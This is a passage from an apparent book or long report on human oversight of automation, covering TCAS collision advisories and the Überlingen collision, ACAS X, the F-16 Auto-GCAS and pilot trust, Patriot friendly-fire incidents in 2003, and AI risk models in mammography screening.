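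Planted errors are also much more common than errors in a good working system. They made up 12% of the events in the flight simulator, half of the medical answers and nearly all of the film answers. Someone who supervises a system that fails once in ten thousand cases may go years without seeing an error, and half-hour experiments cannot show how alert that person will be when one occurs.

If nobody can establish the right answer even afterwards, experimenters can't calculate *d* or *f* and can measure only how often people agreed with the machine. They can still run tests on cases with known answers and assume people behave similarly on the rest. That assumption is weakest for the cases that are hardest to check, where supervisors depend on the machine most.

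## Collision warnings between airliners and the rule for who decides

In the experiments on machine advice, one person judged one answer. Airline pilots have a harder problem, because the advice they get in a near collision is half of a joint plan, and the crew of the other aircraft gets the other half. The plan comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend if one is about to come too close. The United States has required TCAS on larger airliners since the end of 1993, and Europe has since 2000.

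### How two aircraft settle on opposite directions

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, explains how TCAS works without equipment on the ground. Its computer sends radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft automatically reply with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and a series of replies shows how fast the other aircraft is approaching, climbing or descending.

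Every second, the computer recalculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. At high altitude, it issues a traffic advisory when about 48 seconds remain. The crew then looks for the other aircraft but does not manoeuvre. If the two are still due to pass too close with about 35 seconds left, the computer issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction such as "climb, climb". The pilot then switches off the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand.

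When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both computers pick the same direction at the same moment, a fixed tie-break makes one of them switch. The advisories are designed for pilots who react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which moves each aircraft about 700 feet in the remaining 30 seconds. Two aircraft that start at the same height therefore end up about 1,400 feet apart if both crews comply, and about 700 feet apart if one complies and the other stays level. If one complies and the other does the opposite of its advisory, both move in the same direction and remain at the same height as each other.

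TCAS avoids making flight paths cross, so it usually tells the higher aircraft to climb, even when the difference in height is small. In the collision that BFU investigated, the aircraft were seven nautical miles apart and differed in height by about 50 feet when their computers chose which would climb. It was night, and at that distance 50 feet spans about a fifteenth of a degree. Either aircraft could have climbed, provided that the other descended.

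No human could see the crucial agreement between the computers. Each crew's display showed where the other aircraft was and whether it was climbing or descending, but not the advisory its crew had received. The controller did not automatically receive either advisory and had to wait for a pilot to report it by radio.

### The near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, controllers in Tokyo noticed late that a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing through the altitude of a DC-10 from the same airline. The controllers mixed up the two aircraft and told the 747 to descend, according to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission. At the same moment, TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

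According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), a bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, the 747's captain could see the DC-10 and judged that descending would resolve the conflict. He also believed that the controller had taken all the traffic into account. The two aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, both descended until their pilots swerved at the last moment, and they passed about 130 feet apart vertically. The sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747.

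The captain was wrong despite having excellent visibility and a plausible reason. The investigators found that pilots flying high and fast can hardly judge another aircraft's motion by eye until it is very close. If the 747's crew had followed the first advisory, their plane would have been at 37,800 feet when the aircraft were closest, well above the descending DC-10.

In June 2001 the investigators' interim report asked the Japanese government to study how pilots react to collision warnings (The Japan Times, *JAL near-collision report released*, 2001). Their final report is dated 12 July 2002, after the same conflict between the warning system's orders and a controller's had killed 71 people over Germany. Fullbrook (2002) reported that the investigators wanted international rules to give the system's orders precedence.

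### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was handling both while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was also working at a second screen and trying to phone an airport about a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict two and a half minutes ahead. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried to phone him eleven times.

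BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
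| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio; the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

When the Tupolev's first climb advisory sounded, a copilot with no assigned role on the flight said, "It says climb." The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction cut the discussion short. The controller then said the other aircraft was to their right, although it was to their left, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

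Either source of advice would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The collision happened at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The controller gave his instruction seven seconds before TCAS issued its own, and BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if he had not spoken first.

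Such clashes are likely because a controller who notices a conflict late tends to give instructions at about the same time as TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes another case, in which a busy controller told a Boeing 737 to descend when it was less than five nautical miles from an oncoming ATR 72 at the same height. A few seconds later, TCAS instructed the ATR 72 to descend as well.

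### Why crews had a choice, and how the rule changed

The Tupolev's crew could have found written support for either decision. The flight procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation standards agency, stated that nothing in them should prevent pilots from "exercising their best judgement and full authority". Another ICAO document warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it consisted mainly of technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that controllers came first. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, yet also ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision.

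Russian right-of-way rules required a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same height to descend, which is what the Tupolev did. But German rules applied over Überlingen, and BFU, the German accident investigation agency, thought right-of-way had no practical bearing on the accident. It could not establish why the instructor followed the controller instead of TCAS. He may have trusted controllers more, or not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. The airline had no simulator equipped with TCAS, and its pilots had never experienced a real resolution advisory.

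In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey resolution advisories whatever a controller says before, during or after them. ICAO then amended its provisions. According to EUROCONTROL's summary of the current rules, pilots must follow an advisory promptly unless doing so would clearly endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. These duties apply even when the pilots can see the other aircraft. ICAO had already told controllers not to redirect an aircraft once its crew reports an advisory, but this did not help in Zurich because the controller never heard the report.

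Aviation needs an authority rule here because two crews and a controller cannot negotiate in half a minute.

### When the advisory may be wrong

One objection to the rule is that it binds crews even when the advisory is bad. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on the altitudes that other aircraft report. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory to descend, as the new rule requires, and collided with the Tupolev.

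The case for the rule is that coordination fails if each crew decides separately whether to comply. Suppose each crew independently follows its advisory with probability *r* and otherwise does the opposite. The two aircraft move in the same direction with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). If each crew complies nine times out of ten, this happens in 18% of encounters.

One crew also cannot fix a bad plan alone. If the computers have assigned the two directions the wrong way round, a crew that reverses on its own will go the same way as the other aircraft, so both crews would have to reverse. The override condition assumes that a supervisor who catches an error can correct it, which is often false here.

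A crew has good reason to depart from its advisory when the other crew is disobeying its own, as happened at Überlingen, but this is hard to discover in time. The Boeing's copilot saw the Tupolev about nine seconds after the advisory, yet BFU concluded that neither crew could judge the other's flight path by eye soon enough to avoid the collision.

TCAS is better placed to notice, since it receives the other aircraft's altitude throughout. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advisories during an encounter, but only after the aircraft had swapped vertical positions and were more than 100 feet apart. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories. The designers had restricted reversals because frequent changes of direction would undermine trust in the system. European observations of this weakness led to a proposed correction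 in 2004, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory engineers tested in simulations meant to expose the limits of the logic (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). Version 7.1 improved reversals when one aircraft chases another vertically, according to the American aviation regulator, the FAA. ICAO required this version on new aircraft from 2014 and on existing ones from 2017, according to later FAA slides.

The exception for danger to the aircraft covers cases where the crew has information that TCAS does not have, such as a warning that the ground is close.

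### How often crews comply

In *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar recordings from nine million flight hours to measure how often crews followed resolution advisories. They classed 38% of advisories as followed and 58% as not followed or flown in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, adds that the recordings covered 12 months over the core of Europe and that 34% of responses were in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

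If two crews with these habits met, one would comply while the other did the opposite about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.38 × 0.34 = 26%). Collisions are far rarer than this figure might suggest, partly because many advisories concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. The percentages also depend on how responses are scored. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that significantly fewer crews ignored or opposed their advisories under a second scoring method, and that data from the aircraft themselves may be needed to choose between the methods. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL called the study "not well placed" to determine whether safety suffered. Incorrect responses left much less vertical separation in some cases, but there were too few for a statistically significant result.

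Simulator results suggest that many lapses are brief. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found full compliance in 68% of runs, but pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of each advisory's duration. A pilot who responds late or slightly too gently falls short of full compliance, but that is very different from flying opposite to the advisory, as the Tupolev's crew did. Late and imprecise responses therefore seem common, but the share of dangerous ones remains uncertain.

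The 747's captain said he disobeyed because he could see the other aircraft and trusted the controller. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots also disobey because they are reluctant to depart from a controller's clearance or fear questions from the regulator afterwards. Some crews misunderstood the instruction. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes many cases in which pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" climbed or descended faster when they should have reduced their vertical speed. The new version changed the words to "Level off".

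Lack of training also plays a part. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots involved in events where crews did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training was effective in Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. An automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Other crews receive no instructions because their TCAS is out of service or set to give traffic advisories only. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found such aircraft flying over Europe every day.

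### ACAS X and its table of costs

Needless advisories can also reduce trust, as false alarms do elsewhere. Reducing them was one aim of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. (ACAS, short for airborne collision avoidance system, is the international name for such equipment.) TCAS chooses advisories by rules that engineers wrote and fixed over decades, while ACAS X looks them up in a table that a computer calculated in advance.

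The calculation starts from a probabilistic model of encounters. For each combination of heights, vertical speeds, time left and current advisory, the model gives the chance of every possible situation a moment later. It can allow for a pilot who responds slowly or for the other crew doing something unexpected. Engineers also assign each outcome a penalty, which is very high for a near collision and low for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

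The computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest, a method called dynamic programming. The cost of choosing action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *c* is the immediate cost and *P* is the chance of reaching situation *s*′. The last term is the cost of the best action *a*′ available there, which the computer has already calculated because it starts with the later situations.

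A simplified table entry with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 20. Two aircraft are at the same height with 30 seconds left, and the system can alert now or wait ten seconds. If it alerts now, the chance of a near collision is 0.1%, so the expected penalty is 20 + 10 = 30. If it waits, there is a 70% chance that the aircraft will drift safely apart, with no penalty. Otherwise they will still be level with 20 seconds left. Alerting then leaves a 1% chance of a near collision, so the expected penalty is 20 + 100 = 120, and not alerting would be far worse. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.3 × 120 = 36, so the system should alert now. If the chance of drifting apart were 80%, the expected penalty for waiting would be only 24, and the system should wait.

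The real table has millions of entries. In flight, the computer cannot be sure of the exact situation, so it averages each action's penalties across the likely ones and picks the action with the lowest average. The pilot still hears "climb, climb", but no pilot could derive the entry behind it or look through the table to see why the advisory came when it did. Engineers can print any entry, but reading entries one by one would not tell them whether the whole table is safe. The penalties are much easier to discuss. In the example, an alert is worth avoiding if it reduces the chance of a near collision by less than one in 500, and a pilot or regulator can disagree with that without doing the later arithmetic.

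Engineers validated ACAS X mainly by observing its behavior. They fitted statistical models of flight paths to radar recordings, used the models to generate very large numbers of encounters, and ran both TCAS and ACAS X on them. They also replayed recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued advisories. When ACAS X behaved badly, they adjusted the penalties or the model and recalculated the table. ACAS X produced fewer near collisions and fewer needless alerts than TCAS in these comparisons. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published the specification for the airliner version in 2018.

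Simulation can produce more near collisions in a day than airlines have in decades, and it shows exactly which advisories prevented a collision. But if the simulated pilots obey promptly and real ones often don't, the simulations will overstate how many collisions the system prevents. Engineers can also simulate slow or disobedient crews, but they need to know how common such crews are, and the two ways of scoring the European radar data give different answers.

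## An aircraft system pilots came to trust and a missile battery trusted too much

TCAS, the collision warning system in airliners, relies on pilots to carry out its instructions. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) itself takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. Pilots met the idea with "fierce resistance", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), but F-16 pilots have generally received the system well since it entered service in 2014. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, and investigators partly blamed crews who had learned to trust the system too much.

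### Pulling up without asking

In an accident called controlled flight into terrain, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Some pilots black out in a hard turn, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Others concentrate on a target for too long or lose their sense of which way is up. The inner ear gets used to a steady bank, so a pilot in cloud may stop feeling that the aircraft is banking, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. The instruments still show the danger, but for a few seconds the pilot cannot register it.

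*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2011) traces the history of Auto-GCAS back to 1984. It cites an official study from 2005–06 which found that the rate of these accidents had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. Frequent false alarms led pilots to turn the warnings off, and warnings could not help pilots who were unconscious.

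Auto-GCAS uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. The computer projects the flight path and compares it with the profile of the ground beneath. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer rolls it until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the danger has passed. In one case described by Lockheed Martin, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system was already rolling the F-16 upright when he came round and pulled harder.

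The pilot can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off beforehand, which is one reason avoiding collisions comes last among the design aims. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists these aims in order as do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. The first rules out harm to the pilot or the aircraft, and the second rules out interference with the mission. Pilots would have switched off a system that annoyed them, as they did with earlier warnings, and it could not have prevented collisions while off.

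### A second and a half

To avoid needless activations, the designers had to learn how late a pull-up must come before pilots no longer find it premature. In 1997 the Air Force and Sweden ran flight tests in which pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The team measured prematurity by time rather than by height above the ground, which earlier designers had used.

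Pilots generally accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. An aircraft flying at 600 miles per hour covers about 1,300 feet in that time.

The engineers have to fit their allowance for error within the same 1.5 seconds. The map, the navigation system and the prediction of how the aircraft will respond are all slightly wrong, so the computer has to start the recovery early enough to allow for these errors. If they add up to one second, it can start one second early without bothering the pilot. If a poor map raised the total to two seconds, the engineers would have to choose between annoying pilots and occasionally letting an aircraft hit the ground.

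Waiting this long also lets the computer act without measuring the pilot's state of mind, because an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already and one who hasn't is probably in trouble. A system that tried to measure it would face more resistance. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that taking control abruptly because software infers the pilot is overloaded could surprise pilots, threaten their professional identity and make them less willing to rely on the system later.

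### What pilots thought of it

Researchers from the Air Force, NASA and California State University interviewed 15 test pilots and reported the results in two papers. Lyons and colleagues found that the pilots trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also trusted it because it had been reliable in tests and because its maneuver, a wings-level 5 g pull-up, is the one they learn to fly themselves. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues reported that pilots said the system did not activate sooner than they would have acted.

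Koltai and colleagues also asked the pilots to mark their first and latest trust in Auto-GCAS on a graph, against how capable they thought it was. The 11 who did so tended to trust it too little at first, and later only slightly less than its perceived capability warranted. Most (64%) were comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, at which the computer acts and then reports to the person. Those with the least experience of the system gave the lowest levels. The pattern is encouraging, but these pilots had all worked on the system's development, and they were describing their early doubts from memory.

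Reputation affected pilots' trust before they had flown with the system. Those who thought well of the engineers trusted their product more, and pilots preferred to hear about new technology from another pilot rather than from a manager or an engineer. The system's reputation could also suffer unfairly. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, although none of the crashed aircraft carried it. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashes into the ground weeded out weak pilots. Several test pilots said the system would be good for their colleagues but mentioned no benefit to themselves.

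Operational pilots had less direct evidence. Only about 12% of the 142 F-16 pilots who answered an online survey had ever experienced an activation, so most were judging the system largely by what they had heard and by how it behaved when it did not activate. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed their answers and found a strong positive relationship between how useful pilots considered the system and how much they used it. How easy they found it to use was only moderately related to how useful they considered it. A single survey cannot show whether pilots used the system because they found it useful or came to find it useful by flying with it.

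*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and concludes that they generally trusted the system appropriately. Confirmed saves had raised trust, and the researchers had not expected to find that activations left the system's reputation unharmed. Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware. They may often have been right, but a pilot who always blames the hardware will go on trusting software that is at fault.

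Some pilots may trust Auto-GCAS too much. Three of the 15 test pilots said having it would change how pilots fly, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it. Test pilots disagreed about whether the head-up display should show two arrowheads, called chevrons, by default. The chevrons move toward each other and meet when the system takes over, so pilots can see an activation coming and pull up first. But pilots could also use them to judge how low they can get away with flying, and Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons might change how pilots fly on operations. More information about what a machine is about to do usually helps people calibrate their trust, but here it might also tempt pilots to take more risks.

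### Counting the saves

The latest count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The head of its Israeli branch said in December 2026 that Auto-GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which also reported that Israel would soon fit the system to its F-16s. The Air Force's figures are slightly lower. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Its older release, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest save in July 2020.

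What counts as a save is not always clear. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, which keeps the aircraft above a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. Popular Science reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 saves where Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the two disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center counted it because he was disoriented and would probably have kept descending without the alert.

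The counts also leave out needless and harmful activations, so nobody can tell from them how often the system takes control when it shouldn't. It has had faults, since Air Force Reserve Command mentions a test squadron that tries out fixes for problems found in the field. And riskier flying would increase the number of saves without making anyone safer.

Twelve saves are also too few to establish how reliable the system is. Even if it had never missed a crash it should have prevented, its failure rate could still be as high as 22%, by the same 95% standard as the 3/*n* rule. The Air Force's figure that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes refers to past accidents. Flight tests provide further evidence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they include 103 flights that the laboratory completed with NASA before handing the work over to the fighter programs in 2010. The saves mainly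 show that the system works in operations as well as in tests, and they seem to have persuaded other buyers. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy now plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### How Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft

A Patriot battery uses radar to track objects in the sky and guided missiles to shoot them down. Its software classifies these objects, for example as aircraft or ballistic missiles, by features such as speed, height and flight path. The battery also sends a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply identifies a friendly aircraft, but a missing reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because its equipment may have failed. The crew sits in a windowless van and sees each object as a symbol on a screen. A person has to order each launch in semi-automatic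 mode, but in automatic mode, which is mainly for ballistic missiles, the system fires unless somebody stops it.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore believed it was coming for them. The Tornado did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the battery's crew fired, killing both men on board.

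The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The screen showed them the track's speed and path and the lack of an IFF reply, but not why the reply was missing. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another unit and could not compare their picture with anyone else's. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

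Shortly afterwards, a radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. The missile hit the radar, which was part of a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 over Iraq. This time the system had shown a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the launchers were on standby when the track appeared, and that an officer ordered the battery to bring them to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without an order to fire. In Scharre's account there was no ballistic missile, and the Patriot missiles homed in on White's aircraft while searching for a target.

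### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries had engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit at least eight. But the task force also found that IFF had performed poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that the links meant to give batteries a shared picture of the sky had fallen short of expectations. It also criticized the system for operating largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not the conditions in Iraq, where the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

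Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign. If the software recognised every real missile but wrongly classified one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would report nine real missiles and 41 false ones, so only 18% of its missile reports would be right. If it made the mistake once in 10,000 sorties, about 69% would be right. The real problem was harder because several batteries could observe the same aircraft, some of them more than once. The task force put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once.

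A crew cannot tell from a symbol on a screen how likely it is to be an enemy missile. That depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying for each enemy missile, and a crew that has trained mostly on simulated attacks will have learned the wrong ratio. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms. They had also learned to react quickly and engage early.

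The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support them. Adding an approval step alone would not have been enough. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire themselves, but they based it on evidence that the system had already classified.

### Why better automation may need better operators

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot early in its development, and the Army asked him to investigate the human side of the accidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier reports, he blamed the designers for automating whatever they could without thinking enough about what was left for the crew to do. He also blamed the Army for training crews in routine drills, which did not prepare them to judge when the system was wrong.

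According to Hawley, testers had found problems with how Patriot classified tracks long before 2003, but their warnings did little to change how the Army used it. The system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged confidence in automatic operation, and the Army later reduced the experience and training of its crews. Hawley thinks a system that does more of the work needs crews with more skill, though it seemed reasonable that they would need less. He thinks the result was unquestioning trust in a system with known faults.

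*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators also have to notice when the automation is failing, but they get less practice because it usually does the work for them. The more capable the system, the rarer and stranger its failures are likely to be, and the more an operator has to know to recognise one. The algebra of overrides leads to much the same conclusion.

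This argument applies when safety depends on the operator catching the machine's errors, as it did with Patriot. It does not apply to Auto-GCAS, which can save an unconscious student pilot because nobody has to confirm its judgement in the last second and a half. In cases like Patriot, armies might do better to improve the automation, or use it less, than to look for experts who can stay alert through long shifts in which almost nothing happens.

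Expertise also has limits when evidence is missing. An expert in the battery that shot down the Tornado could not have repaired the aircraft's IFF or seen the data from other radars. But they might have known that the software sometimes mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that Iraq was much less likely to have such a missile than the coalition was to have an aircraft returning. Knowing this, they might have waited for the track to change.

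### Feedback, false activations and training

Waiting is much less risky for Auto-GCAS than for Patriot. Its engineers can use the aircraft's performance and the shape of the ground to calculate the last safe moment to pull up, so the system loses little by waiting until then. A Patriot crew that holds its fire against a real anti-radiation missile may die, so the designers could not make Patriot safe simply by making it slower to fire. A wrong launch also cannot be undone, whereas a pilot can usually take back the controls and carry on after a needless pull-up, although it can spoil an attack or be dangerous in combat.

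The pilot also knows at once when an activation was needless. Activations are rare, but the chevrons give pilots regular feedback, because on any low pass they can compare the system's prediction with the ground in front of them. A Patriot crew normally sees only a symbol with a label. Unless someone later checks the track against flight records, the crew may never learn that the system labeled a harmless aircraft as a missile for half a minute.

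Auto-GCAS was also easier to test than Patriot. Terrain is fixed and mapped, so test pilots could fly at real mountains in the aircraft that would carry the system. A realistic test of Patriot would have needed thousands of friendly flights, several batteries with overlapping radars and some aircraft with broken IFF. But better tests might not have prevented the accidents, because the Army already knew about some of the faults.

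F-16 pilots know how to fly the recovery themselves, so they can judge whether the computer did it well. The test pilots among them had also been trained to be sceptical of new systems. Patriot crews had few chances to practise classifying tracks without the software, and they were trained to believe it.

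## Breast cancer screening with AI that finds signs radiologists cannot see

Breast cancer screening provides better feedback than Patriot crews get, though it comes slowly. When a radiologist recalls a woman because of her mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, further tests show whether she has cancer. When a radiologist misses a cancer, doctors usually find it later and record it in a registry. Researchers can therefore measure how well an AI system reads mammograms without understanding how it does so.

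### Marking a tumour or predicting one

Detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. A radiologist who overlooked a small mass can see it once the software marks it, and can also see when a mark is on harmless tissue. Risk software instead estimates how likely a woman is to develop cancer in the next few years, using patterns across an image that may contain no tumour at all. It has no spot to mark, so a radiologist cannot tell from the image whether the estimate is right.

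Many interval cancers, which appear between screenings, show no sign that radiologists can see on the previous mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. Even in hindsight, they found no sign of cancer in 82 of the women (69%). A second human opinion would not have helped these women, but an accurate risk estimate might have if it had led to an earlier appointment or a more sensitive scan.

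A single program can do some of both jobs. Transpara, a commercial detection program, scores mammograms from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of them at each score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that an older version gave the top score to 45% of mammograms that came before an interval cancer. Radiologists had cleared all of these women. Probably some but not all of the images showed a tumour that the radiologists missed, and the score alone does not show which ones did.

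### How researchers train and check a risk model

To build a risk model, researchers collect old mammograms, link them to records of who later developed breast cancer and when, and adjust a neural network until its estimates fit the records. They don't specify which patterns it should use. Mirai, which Adam Yala, Regina Barzilay and colleagues at MIT published in 2021, estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. It starts from a baseline risk and adds zero or more for each further year, so the five-year risk is never lower than the two-year risk. If a woman's records stop after three years, they are still used to train the estimates for those three years.

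The researchers then test the finished model on mammograms it has not trained on, preferably from other hospitals. One measure of how well it ranks women by risk is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who developed cancer than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On a similar measure, Mirai scored between 0.75 and 0.84 at seven hospitals in five countries. Scores in this range are useful, but the model's predictions of who will develop cancer are far from certain.

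The estimates should also be right on average, so that about 3% of the women with an estimated risk of 3% develop cancer. No single case can show that they are wrong, because even if they are right, about 97 out of 100 of these women will stay healthy and about 3 will not. A radiologist would have to follow thousands of women for years to find out whether the estimates were accurate. Researchers also have to leave out cancers that doctors diagnosed soon after the mammogram, because a model can appear to predict future cancers by detecting tumours that are already there.

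Regulators have begun to accept such models. In 2025 the FDA, the American medical regulator, authorised Clairity Breast, which estimates five-year risk from a routine mammogram. Transpara already had FDA approval and the CE mark that European law requires, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. But an accurate risk estimate helps only if the extra scans that follow do more good than harm, which accuracy figures do not measure.

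### A hidden signal can be a clue or a shortcut

A neural network may use any feature of an image that predicts the outcome, including ones its designers never thought of. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to recognise patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists had widely believed to be almost impossible. The models achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

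The researchers tested several possible explanations for the models' performance. On mammograms, breast density alone gave an AUC of 0.54, and density with age gave 0.61, so neither explained the result. Body-mass index gave only 0.55 on the chest X-ray data. A model that used one-ninth of a chest X-ray did almost as well in most cases as one that used all of it. Models kept working even after filters removed so much detail that the radiologists on the team could not tell the image was an X-ray. The team never found a body part, texture or disease that accounted for the signal.

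Some hidden signals have ordinary explanations. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound videos and did not carry over well between institutions. The models seemed to rely on other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups. But this does not explain the X-ray results, which did carry over.

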